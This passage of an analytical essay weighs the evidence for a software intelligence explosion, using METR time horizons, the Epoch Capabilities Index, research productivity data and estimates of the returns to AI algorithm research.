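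Even a sudden rise in the horizon toward infinity would be hard to interpret. METR (2026) finds it plausible that a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon, since no task would be too long for it. The horizon would then have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. But it could become infinite when machines had only matched humans on long projects, without an intelligence explosion beyond the human level.

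### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a measure that covers more kinds of ability. It is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score per model. They assume that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

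result = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50 percent when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D, and α sets how quickly the score rises with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted all these values at once to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

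The capability of the best models rose roughly linearly over time, by about 0.55 units a year. It also rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. With algorithms held fixed, a tenfold increase in computation added about 0.39 units. GPT-5 was 1.05 units above GPT-4, and closing that gap with computation alone would have taken about 500 times as much.

This looks like Thorstad's pattern of exponential inputs and linear gains. But Ho and colleagues also found that capability predicts METR's time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), through the formula

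time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

By this formula, the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 correspond to a 48-fold increase in the horizon. Much the same improvement appears linear on one measure and exponential on the other.

ECI cannot be used to determine whether intelligence grows exponentially, because it has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one benchmark. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes the index published by the research organisation Epoch AI, which instead assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Converting Ho and colleagues' estimates to that scale puts GPT-4 at about 125, if the anchor is the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5 is therefore 66 percent above GPT-4 on the original scale and 20 percent above it on the published one. Because these percentages depend on where zero is set, they do not provide a meaningful growth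 rate to compare with the singularity hypothesis.

The index also combines different skills into one number. Claude models do better than their scores predict on a coding benchmark and worse on one that includes images. The mix of benchmarks also affects the result, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably favors mathematics and reasoning. ECI is useful for ranking models but a poor guide to how much more a higher-ranked model could achieve.

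### Hardware, algorithms and what remains of the objection

The time horizon allows a more direct test of Thorstad's inference. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms, so the differences between them mostly reflect computing power. A 1 percent increase in training computation lengthened the horizon by about 0.45 percent, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the computation.

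This relationship is clearly sublinear, but it is a power law, so exponential growth in computing power still produces exponential growth in the horizon. Thorstad's inference therefore fails on this scale. The result is tentative because it comes from only two model families and the gains seem to level off for the largest models. If they do, further growth will require much more computing power than the power law suggests.

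Training computation also grew too slowly to explain the observed trend by itself. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train leading models doubled every 5.3 months, and that the horizon at 80 percent success doubled every 6.8 months. At Whitfill and colleagues' rate of return, the extra computation alone would have doubled the horizon about every 12 months. The extra computation therefore accounts for 58 percent of the growth, which leaves 42 percent for better algorithms.

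Tadepalli puts the algorithmic share of progress at 46 percent, with a range of 31 to 71 percent, and attributes the estimate to Whitfill and colleagues. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would have risen by about 0.3 of the 0.55 units a year with computation held constant, which implies a share slightly over half. Their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units means that algorithms could account for anywhere from less than a fifth of the progress to nearly all of it.

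A large contribution from algorithms weakens the objection, because slow returns to hardware alone then no longer limit progress. But returns to algorithms are also sublinear. Doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling computation, so on a fixed stock of chips, efficiency would have to rise 4.6-fold to double the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency rises about 3.5-fold a year, with a confidence interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. At the central rate, better algorithms alone would double the horizon every 14 or 15 months and lengthen it a thousandfold in 12 years. At the horizon's observed growth rate, which also reflects hardware growth, the same gain takes less than six years.

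Even the 12-year figure assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace without more hardware. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the main model used by Whitfill and colleagues treats it as the only input to algorithmic progress. In that model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of the horizon. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, Whitfill and colleagues predict that AI systems will reach a one-month horizon in 2033, instead of 2029, the date implied by the past trend. The model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, so it is not evidence against one, but it shows how much of the apparent contribution of algorithms might depend on hardware.

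Thorstad's objection also does not address Bostrom's point that more hardware can run more copies of a system, even if no copy becomes more intelligent. Tadepalli doubts that more copies can fully make up for a lack of ability, since no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. More copies would therefore help most with tasks that each copy can already do.

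The objection does defeat any argument that infers equal growth in intelligence directly from the growth of chips. At Whitfill and colleagues' rate of return, a thousandfold longer horizon requires about four million times as much effective computation, from hardware and algorithms together. But under a power law, exponential growth in effective computation still produces exponential growth in the horizon, at a rate lower by a constant factor. If effective computation grew hyperbolically, the horizon would too. Chip research has become less productive, so any such acceleration would probably have to come from algorithms. Whether algorithms can provide it depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find.

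## Falling research productivity and the threshold for acceleration

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, and compares the search for them to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The first fish live near the surface and bite readily, so each takes minutes to catch. The rest live deeper and are harder to fool, so each takes hours, then days. If AI research is like this, self-improving machines will need more and more effort for each gain.

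*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study measuring research productivity, found that it was falling in most of the industries and products it examined. These data support Thorstad's claim that ideas become harder to find, but they don't by themselves rule out an intelligence explosion.

### How to measure research productivity

Bloom and colleagues split growth into two factors:

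growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The growth rate is a percentage, such as the yearly percentage increase in the number of transistors on a chip. Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of college graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. If growth stays the same while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved.

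For Moore's law, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses the research spending of more than 35 multinational companies. For conglomerates, it counts only a share of the spending, based on how many of the company's patents concerned semiconductors. Chip density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Research productivity therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its original level.

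Wages are an imperfect measure because the average graduate may become less able as more people go to college, so the wage of an equally able graduate may have risen faster than the records suggest. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) repeats the calculations with wages that rise 1 percentage point a year faster. The table shows these more cautious results. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labor and capital.

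| Field | Measure of progress | Period | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | Growth in total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | −4.1% |
| Computer chips | Growth in chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% |
| Semiconductor industry | Growth in total factor productivity | 1975–2011 | −4.6% |
| American farming | Growth in total factor productivity | 1970–2007 | −2.7% |
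| Corn | Growth in yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −8.9% or −5.2% |
| Cotton | Growth in yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −2.4% or +2.3% |
| New drugs | Number of approvals | 1970–2015 | −2.5% |

The two figures for each crop come from a narrow measure of research, which covers only work on the biological efficiency of the seeds, and a broad measure, which adds work on crop protection. Cotton research became more productive on one of these measures, an exception to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look".

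Thorstad cites figures from Alston and colleagues showing that, in developed countries between 1971 and 1991, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 percent after inflation while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. This implies that research productivity fell by nearly half, or about 3 percent a year, close to the table's result for American farming. The OECD adds that the slowdown in American farming extends beyond yields, and that a changing climate or more pests cannot easily explain it.

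In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted new molecular entities, which are approved drugs whose compound is not a version of an existing one. Research effort rose ninefold from 1970. Research productivity fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, and by 2014 it was down by a factor of 5.

Scannell and colleagues (2012), whom Thorstad also cites, found a much steeper fall. A billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Their fall is steeper partly because their record starts earlier, and partly because researchers' wages rose faster than prices, so the same inflation-adjusted sum hired fewer people. Neither count measures how much good each drug does. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied particular diseases, measuring effort by scientific articles or clinical trials and progress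 by years of life saved. According to the OECD, they again found that constant effort brought steadily smaller improvements.

The choice of cases weakens this evidence. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that Bloom and colleagues could include only fields where they could match progress to the research behind it. Bloom and colleagues left out the falling price of light, for example, because it depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up these research efforts. Even so, the measured declines are large enough that moderate errors would not reverse most of them.

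### Three causes of the decline

Research productivity can fall for at least three reasons, and AI researchers would not escape all of them.

One reason research productivity falls is that easy ideas run out. Thorstad calls this a feature of problems, not of the agents who work on them. Any sensible researcher makes the easiest discoveries first, so replacing human researchers with machines does not restore the supply of easy discoveries. AI researchers could make the remaining discoveries faster, but they would still find each one harder than the last.

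Another explanation for falling research productivity is the burden of knowledge, a term associated with the economist Benjamin Jones. As a field grows, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything, so they train for longer and specialize more narrowly. AI systems would escape much of this burden, because a developer trains a system once and every copy then has the same knowledge. Thorstad accepts that artificial agents excel at handling large stocks of knowledge, but he sees only "a sliver of truth" in this objection, because easy ideas would still run out.

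The concession matters more than Thorstad suggests. Bloom and colleagues' measurements combine the two causes, since longer training and harder problems both lower measured productivity. If much of the measured decline comes from the burden of knowledge, the productivity of AI researchers would fall more slowly than that of human researchers has. These data cannot show how much of the decline comes from that burden.

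The third cause is duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". When more people work on a problem at once, some of them try the same things. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, and another that found only weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows. Bloom and colleagues mention Akcigit and Liu's suggestion that drug companies increasingly repeat each other's dead ends.

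AI researchers might duplicate more or less work than humans do. Copies within one company could share every failed experiment immediately, which competing drug companies do not do. But copies of the same system tend to have the same ideas and blind spots. Making researchers faster would help more reliably than adding more of them, because one who thinks ten times as fast can use each result to choose the next step, which ten working in parallel cannot do.

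### Jones's equation

A standard model of research includes all three causes. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced it in 1995 to explain growth in the whole economy, and economists have since applied it to individual technologies. One can write it as

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

The symbols have the following meanings when the technology is AI software:

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is its improvement per unit of time.
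- R is research effort, the combined input of researchers, AI labor and computing power.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ measures how much progress rises with effort at any one time. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, duplication is so common that twice the effort brings only 41 percent more.
- β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If β is 0, the same effort always produces the same percentage growth. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth from a given effort by 24 percent.

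Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ·R^λ / A^β

If β is above 0 and research effort stays fixed, A keeps rising and growth slows down. For growth to stay constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. The growth rate of R multiplied by λ then equals the growth rate of A multiplied by β, so

growth rate of A / growth rate of R = λ/β = r

This ratio, r, is called the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency, A, doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Under steady growth, yearly effort doubles as often as cumulative effort, so either can be used to calculate r. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles.

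### Letting AI supply the research

In the past, R rose because companies and governments hired more people and bought more equipment. In the argument for a software intelligence explosion, AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips replace these people. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of a system of given ability, if the computation needed to run a system falls as fast as the computation needed to train it. Research effort is then proportional to A, so R = c·A for some constant c.

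Putting this into the equation for the growth rate gives

growth rate = δ·(c·A)^λ / A^β = δ·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

Everything except A is now constant, so the growth rate rises with A exactly when λ > β, that is, when r > 1. If r = 1, growth is exponential, and if r < 1, growth slows down. The threshold depends only on the ratio of λ to β, so growth can accelerate despite a lot of duplication, provided ideas get harder to find slowly enough.

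This condition matches the one from the first section, that the elasticity of yearly improvements with respect to A must exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the total elasticity by adding the strengths of two feedback loops. In the direct loop, existing algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, and its strength is 1 − β. In the indirect loop, better algorithms lead to more capable AI systems, which do more research, and its strength is λ if R is proportional to A. The sum, 1 + λ − β, exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β.

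Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and r is 1.25. Then β is 0.4, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or 0.933, times as long as the last, which is about 7 percent less time. The times form a shrinking series:

1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 15

If the first doubling takes a year, the formula reaches infinity after about 15 years. With the same values of λ and β but a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling would take 32 percent longer than the last, so the difference is due entirely to the growing number of AI researchers.

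If r is 0.8, then β is 0.625. Each doubling takes about 9 percent longer than the last (a factor of 2^0.125), so the total time grows without limit.

The table shows how long 10 and 22 doublings take, as multiples of the time the first doubling takes. Ten doublings multiply algorithmic efficiency by about a thousand. Twenty-two multiply it by about four million, which is roughly what a thousandfold longer time horizon would require at the rate of return that Whitfill and colleagues measured.

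| Returns to research (λ = 0.5) | 10 doublings | 22 doublings | Infinite efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.25 | 7.5 | 12 | 15 |
| r = 1 | 10 | 22 | never |
| r = 0.8 | 15 | 63 | never |

Over ten doublings, the slowest case takes about twice as long as the fastest, and over 22 it takes more than five times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, 22 doublings take 6 years at r = 1.25 and 32 years at r = 0.8. The value of r therefore matters most to defenders whose argument requires intelligence itself, not only efficiency, to rise by a large factor.

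The threshold does not determine how fast growth is when AI systems take over the research. If they immediately multiplied research effort by ten, progress would become about 3.2 times as fast with λ at 0.5. This speedup would occur whether r was above or below 1, but if r was below 1, it would gradually fade as further improvements became harder to find.

### Falling productivity within an explosion

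Research productivity falls steeply even when growth accelerates. At r = 1.25, ten doublings of efficiency multiply research effort by 1,024 but only double the growth rate, so each unit of effort produces 1/512 as much growth as it did at the start. This 512-fold fall is far larger than the eighteenfold fall for Moore's law.

Falling research productivity alone therefore does not refute an intelligence explosion. Jones's equation already includes it through β, and growth can still accelerate if research effort rises quickly enough. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for the singularity hypothesis, including Davidson's and Roodman's, build falling productivity into their models. He replies that even a small decline becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. But growth in research effort also compounds over those cycles, so the outcome depends on whether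 effort rises faster than productivity falls.

Thorstad's main example from computing is Moore's law. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over 4 doublings. The ratio of transistor doublings to effort doublings is therefore about 5, far above the threshold for acceleration.

Bloom and colleagues' growth rates give the same answer. A doubling every two years is a continuously compounded growth rate of about 35 percent a year. Research productivity fell by 5.8 percent a year on the cautious wage figures, which implies a fall of about 6.8 percent on the original ones. Since Moore's law held steady, research effort must have risen at the same rates. Dividing 35 percent by these rates gives a ratio of 6 on the cautious figures and about 5 on the original ones. The appendix also reports a β of 0.2 for Moore's law, which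 again gives an r of 5 when λ is 1.

Duplicated research does not change this result. If λ was 0.5, 18 times the effort was worth only about 4.2 times as much after duplication, so ideas became about 4.2 times harder to find instead of 18 times. Both λ and β are then half as large, so r is still about 5.

Solomonoff's speed explosion, which takes four years in total, corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, because the work needed for each doubling never grows. If β is 0.2, as in the chip data, each doubling takes 43 percent less time than the last instead of 50 percent less. The whole series then takes 4.7 years, so the falling productivity that Thorstad emphasizes would delay this hypothetical explosion by less than nine months.

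A skeptic can find better evidence in the other fields. If λ is 1, r equals 1/β. Bloom and colleagues' cautious estimates of β then imply an r of about 0.4 for the American economy, 0.6 for American farming and between 0.2 and 0.3 for corn. For individual companies, r ranges from 0.6 to 1.25, depending on the measure of output. Where r is below 1, growth would slow even if every improvement brought a proportionate increase in research effort. These low ratios are a stronger objection to an explosion than falling research productivity alone.

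### Why the ratio for chips does not carry over to intelligence

The ratio of 5 is for transistor counts, but r depends on which output is measured. Suppose intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors raised to the power 0.1. Then 21 doublings of the transistor count produce only about 2 doublings of intelligence. Research effort doubled 4 times over the same period, so r for intelligence is about 0.5. If each doubling of transistors instead adds a fixed amount of intelligence, r falls toward zero as progress continues. The objection that intelligence rises more slowly than hardware therefore also applies to using this ratio for intelligence.

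Even within the chip industry, the estimate of r depends on how progress is measured. When Bloom and colleagues measured the semiconductor industry's progress by total factor productivity instead of chip density, they estimated β at 0.3 instead of 0.2, which lowers r from about 5 to about 3. Erdil and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether to use a measure of efficiency, its logarithm or its exponential. They recommend the scale on which exponential growth in research effort should eventually produce exponential growth in output. This rule helps with chips, which have a long record of research effort and output, but intelligence has no such record.

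A high r also causes acceleration only if the output adds to research effort. Let k be the percentage increase in research effort that results from a 1 percent increase in A. The derivation above assumed that k is 1. In general, the growth rate rises with A when

k·r > 1

For most of the history of Moore's law, better chips helped engineers design chips, but people did the research, and companies expanded it by hiring more researchers. The record therefore shows how chip density responded to research effort, but not how much research effort denser chips would supply by themselves.

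Defenders can argue that k might be close to 1 in the future because, as in Bostrom's argument from hardware, chips with twice as many transistors might run twice as many AI researchers. The high ratio for chips would then be relevant to a feedback loop in which AI systems design better hardware. But each cycle requires new chips, and usually new factories, so this loop can't produce an explosion on fixed hardware. To argue for a software intelligence explosion, defenders need an estimate of r from AI algorithms.

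Any such estimate will face the measurement problems that Erdil and colleagues describe. A narrow count of the people working on one system usually grows faster than a broad count of everyone in the field, because it starts from a smaller number, so it gives a lower r for the same progress. A measure of software research may also leave out the growing computing power that researchers use for experiments. Erdil and colleagues often find that no measure of research effort fits Jones's equation significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Any precise value of r is therefore doubtful, whether it supports the singularity hypothesis or counts against it.

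### If returns fall as ideas run out

The derivation also assumes that λ and β stay constant. Skeptics can answer that r may fall as ideas run out, in which case a value above 1 today would mean only that growth is accelerating now. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the elasticities in their model need not be constant, and they think bottlenecks will probably weaken the feedback loops.

Even a small, steady rise in β can greatly slow growth over time. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and r starts at 1.25, as before, but β rises by 0.02 with each doubling of efficiency. Growth speeds up for the first five doublings, peaking at about 23 percent above its starting rate, so an observer who measured r during the first few would think an explosion was beginning. Growth returns to its starting rate after eleven doublings, and by the end of the 22nd it is less than a fifth as fast as at the start. The first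 ten doublings take about 9 times as long as the first one, compared with 7.5 times when r is constant. The first 22 take about 36 times as long, compared with 12 times when r is constant.

Defenders can point out that research productivity does not always decline steadily. In drug research, it more than doubled between 2007 and 2014. Erdil and colleagues found that the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. A new method can lead researchers to ideas they have not yet explored, and a large number of AI researchers might find new methods sooner. But drug research in 2014 was still a fifth as productive as in 1970, and one jump in a chess program does not show how often such methods will appear.

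Moore's law gives defenders a better precedent, because its roughly 21 doublings are nearly as many as the longer calculation requires. r averaged about 5 over that period, but it could still have fallen along the way. Thorstad reports that most forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade or think it has already ended. Even a technology with unusually high returns can therefore slow down after a few decades.

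The higher r starts, the further it can fall before growth stops accelerating. It can lose four-fifths of its value if it starts at 5, but only one-fifth if it starts at 1.25.

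## Estimates of the returns to AI software research

A software intelligence explosion requires r to exceed 1 for AI algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Since 2024, several groups have estimated r from data on past software research. Most of their central estimates lie between 0.8 and 1.6, close enough to 1 that modest changes in the data can move them across it.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

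The simplest method divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, provide figures for OpenAI since it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its staff grew at a continuously compounded rate of about 0.85 a year, which means that it multiplied by 2.3 each year. They put the growth rate of efficiency in training language models at about 1.1, or threefold a year. With staff as the measure of research effort,

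r = 1.1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.29

Efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year, while the number of research staff doubled about 1.2 times a year. If staff were the only input to research, AI systems that replaced them could make progress accelerate even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

This ratio equals r only when both growth rates have been steady for some time. Let g_A be the growth rate of efficiency and g_R the growth rate of research effort. Jones's equation implies that g_A itself rises or falls each year at the rate

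λ·g_R − β·g_A

When g_A is steady, this expression is zero and the ratio equals r. The ratio is lower than r when progress is speeding up and higher when it is slowing down. If β is 0.4 and g_A rises by 10 percent a year, from 1.1 to 1.21 and so on, the true r would be about 1.59 instead of 1.29.

Ho and Whitfill assume a constant rate of progress because the available data give only an average, but they consider the evidence for this assumption weak. Progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. If so, the simple ratio is too low.

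### Chess programs and other software

The best data come from the chess program Stockfish. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each update adds. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into computing time, so an update that adds as many points as a doubling of speed counts as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, gives a central estimate of 0.83 for r, with a standard error of 0.15.

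If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 13 percent chance that r is above 1, so Epoch AI treats the result as only weak evidence against an explosion. The number of tests is also a debatable measure of effort, because cheaper computing allows more tests without more developers or better ideas. Chess programmers also have a single goal that a computer can score automatically, which AI researchers usually lack.

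Erdil and colleagues also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under fixed limits) and SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions). For each field they had only one average rate of progress, which they compared with the number of people publishing relevant work. The median estimate of r exceeds 1 in all four, but none of the differences is statistically significant. One data point per field is not enough to check whether Jones's equation fits.

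Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because its data are the best. That is reasonable as a judgment about data quality, but chess is less relevant than computer vision, which is a branch of AI research. The computer vision data are poorer and give a median estimate of 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4.

Ho and Whitfill applied a similar method to language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimate was again above 1 and was higher than the estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning, but all three were very uncertain.

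### Forethought's range

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Eth and Davidson make the fullest case that r is above 1. They start from the five estimates by Erdil and colleagues and add a rough one for algorithms in general. An earlier study of many classes of algorithms found a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year on large problems. In the United States, programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7 percent a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4.

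Eth and Davidson warn readers not to rely on this figure, with good reason. Close to half of the algorithm classes barely improved, so r was near zero for them. The number of programmers is also a poor measure of the effort that went into improving basic algorithms, because most programmers write ordinary software and never try to improve one.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates upward. They think r might rise by a factor of up to two when better training methods are combined with other gains, such as techniques that make a finished model run faster. New capabilities, which efficiency measures only partly capture, might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess for AI software as a whole is that r lies between about 1 and 4. This range is a judgment rather than a measurement, and both upward adjustments are guesses.

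Their range also describes a period when computing power was growing. For a fixed stock of chips, they lower it to between about 0.5 and 2. The geometric mean of those bounds is 1, so even these defenders' estimates are consistent with software progress either speeding up or slowing down.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, extends this work. They estimate a probability of about 60 percent that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its specific numbers. Because their forecast builds on the earlier report, it isn't independent evidence about r.

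| Field | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | Estimate of r | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Erdil and colleagues) | Rating gains, converted to computing time | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Chess is far from AI research |
| Computer vision (Erdil and colleagues) | Computation needed for training | Publishing authors | 1.4 | One average growth rate |
| Reinforcement learning (Erdil and colleagues) | Data needed for training | Publishing authors | 1.6 | Measures data, not computation |
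| Linear programming (Erdil and colleagues) | Efficiency of solvers | Publishing authors | 1.1 | One average growth rate |
| SAT solvers (Erdil and colleagues) | Efficiency of solvers | Publishing authors | 3.5 | One average growth rate |
| Algorithms in general (Forethought) | Median efficiency gain | Programming jobs and degrees | About 4 | Effort and progress poorly matched |
| AI software, growing hardware (Forethought) | Several | Several | 1 to 4 | Rests on judgment |
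| AI software, fixed hardware (Forethought) | Several | Several | 0.5 to 2 | Rests on judgment |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | Computation needed for training | Published papers | Above 1 | Omits ideas from other fields |

### How fast algorithms improve

Every estimate for language models depends on how fast their algorithms have improved. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measured this by the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Forethought reports the paper's estimate as a doubling of efficiency about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, or close to a threefold gain each year. The 95 percent interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

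This figure covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers also improve models afterwards by training them further on particular tasks, writing better prompts, or adding software that lets them use tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single such innovation often improved a model as much as using five times the training computation would have, at least within a particular domain.

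Prices give a broader estimate. For models of equal performance, the amount of text a customer can buy per dollar has doubled about every 3.6 months since November 2021, or grown tenfold a year. But prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or companies accept smaller profits. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling every 6 months, or fourfold growth a year, which is between the two estimates. Tadepalli estimates an efficiency return of 1.07 and finds that the rate of efficiency progress contributes more to the uncertainty about an explosion than any other input.

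Most of these data concern the computation needed to train a model, but the argument for an explosion depends on how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Ho and Whitfill note that training efficiency is a suitable proxy for this number only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training computation. If extra training computation makes each researcher only slightly better, the same gains in training efficiency strengthen the feedback loop less.

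Gundlach and colleagues raise a different problem in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), arguing that much of the measured progress appears only at large scale. Suppose a new design needs half as much computation as the old one in small training runs, but a tenth as much in large ones. As companies move from small runs to large ones, its measured advantage grows from twofold to tenfold without any new invention.

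Growing hardware would then be responsible for part of the threefold yearly gain. If it accounted for half of the growth rate, research would account for only 0.55 of the 1.1, and r for OpenAI's staff would fall from 1.29 to 0.65. The largest companies already train at a scale where such designs help, and they would keep the past gains from them if their hardware stopped growing. But r concerns future gains, and on fixed chips this source of growth would disappear.

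Eth and Davidson themselves accept a similar possibility. Each increase in computing power may have let researchers look for algorithms at a scale nobody had explored, where easy ideas remained. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale, and returns might diminish faster than in the past.

### What counts as research effort

Research effort is just as hard to measure. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, which let information skip past a layer of the network and were heavily inspired by work in computer vision. But counting every computer vision paper would include a lot of research that never helped language models.

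A count limited to OpenAI leaves out the academic work that its researchers draw on. Staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. Ho and Whitfill mention the possible reply that outside ideas may be much less useful because nobody knows whether they will work at the scale of the largest models.

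Headcounts may also overstate the growth of research effort. Erdil and colleagues cite an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. If so, doubling a company's staff less than doubles its research effort, and an estimate of r based on headcount is too low.

Counting computing power instead of people has a larger effect on the estimate. OpenAI's yearly spending on computing grew at a rate of about 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year, faster than its staff did. With computing power alone as the measure of effort, r is 1.1 / 1.3, or about 0.85. The result is now below the threshold, although the company, the years and the progress are the same as in the first calculation.

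Researchers need both, so Ho and Whitfill combine them. They let ε be the percentage increase in research effort that comes from 1 percent more computing power. In a competitive market, ε should equal the share of the research budget that goes to computing. OpenAI's 2024 budget contained $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, which makes the share 59 percent. A fuller calculation, which counts only research staff and includes the shares they receive in the company, gives about 75 percent. With ε set at 0.67, between these two figures,

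g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The exact value of ε makes little difference here, since r is 0.99 at 59 percent and 0.93 at 75 percent. The rate of algorithmic progress matters far more. If efficiency rose 3.2-fold a year instead of threefold, r would be just above 1. The table combines four rates of progress with the three measures of effort.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Staff only | Staff and computing | Computing only |
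|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end for pretraining) | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 2.8-fold (central estimate for pretraining) | 1.22 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 4-fold (Eth and Davidson's compromise) | 1.63 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| 10-fold (fall in prices) | 2.72 | 2.01 | 1.78 |

The estimates range from 0.46 to 2.72 under the same theory. They also combine data from different periods, since the central estimate for pretraining covers 2012 to 2023, while OpenAI's staff and computing figures start in late 2022.

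### Which input AI systems would supply

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems supply the labor of researchers, but the stock of chips stays the same. The return to labor alone is then the relevant quantity, and in Ho and Whitfill's formula it is

(1 − ε)·r = 0.33 × 0.96 ≈ 0.32

This is about a quarter of the 1.29 estimated from the number of staff alone. That estimate attributed all of OpenAI's progress to its staff, including the part that came from its growing computing power. Ho and Whitfill conclude that correcting for computing power cuts all their estimates of r by a factor of three, to below 1.

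Their correction assumes that fixed chips mean a fixed capacity for experiments. Forethought gives the defender's answer that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that compute halves whenever efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Both inputs then double together, so the correction is no longer needed and r returns to 0.96. With a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, r is 0.40 if experiment capacity is fixed and 1.20 if it grows with efficiency.

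Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. This is good evidence that researchers can forecast how a known design will perform, but weaker evidence that they can use small experiments to find the best new design, particularly if Gundlach and colleagues are right that many improvements show their full value only at large scale.

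### How far the estimates support either side

The estimates weaken the skeptical argument that AI software research has low returns because research in the rest of the economy does. Software research has much higher returns than research in the American economy as a whole, where Epoch AI reports a median r of only 0.25 after repeating Bloom and colleagues' calculation.

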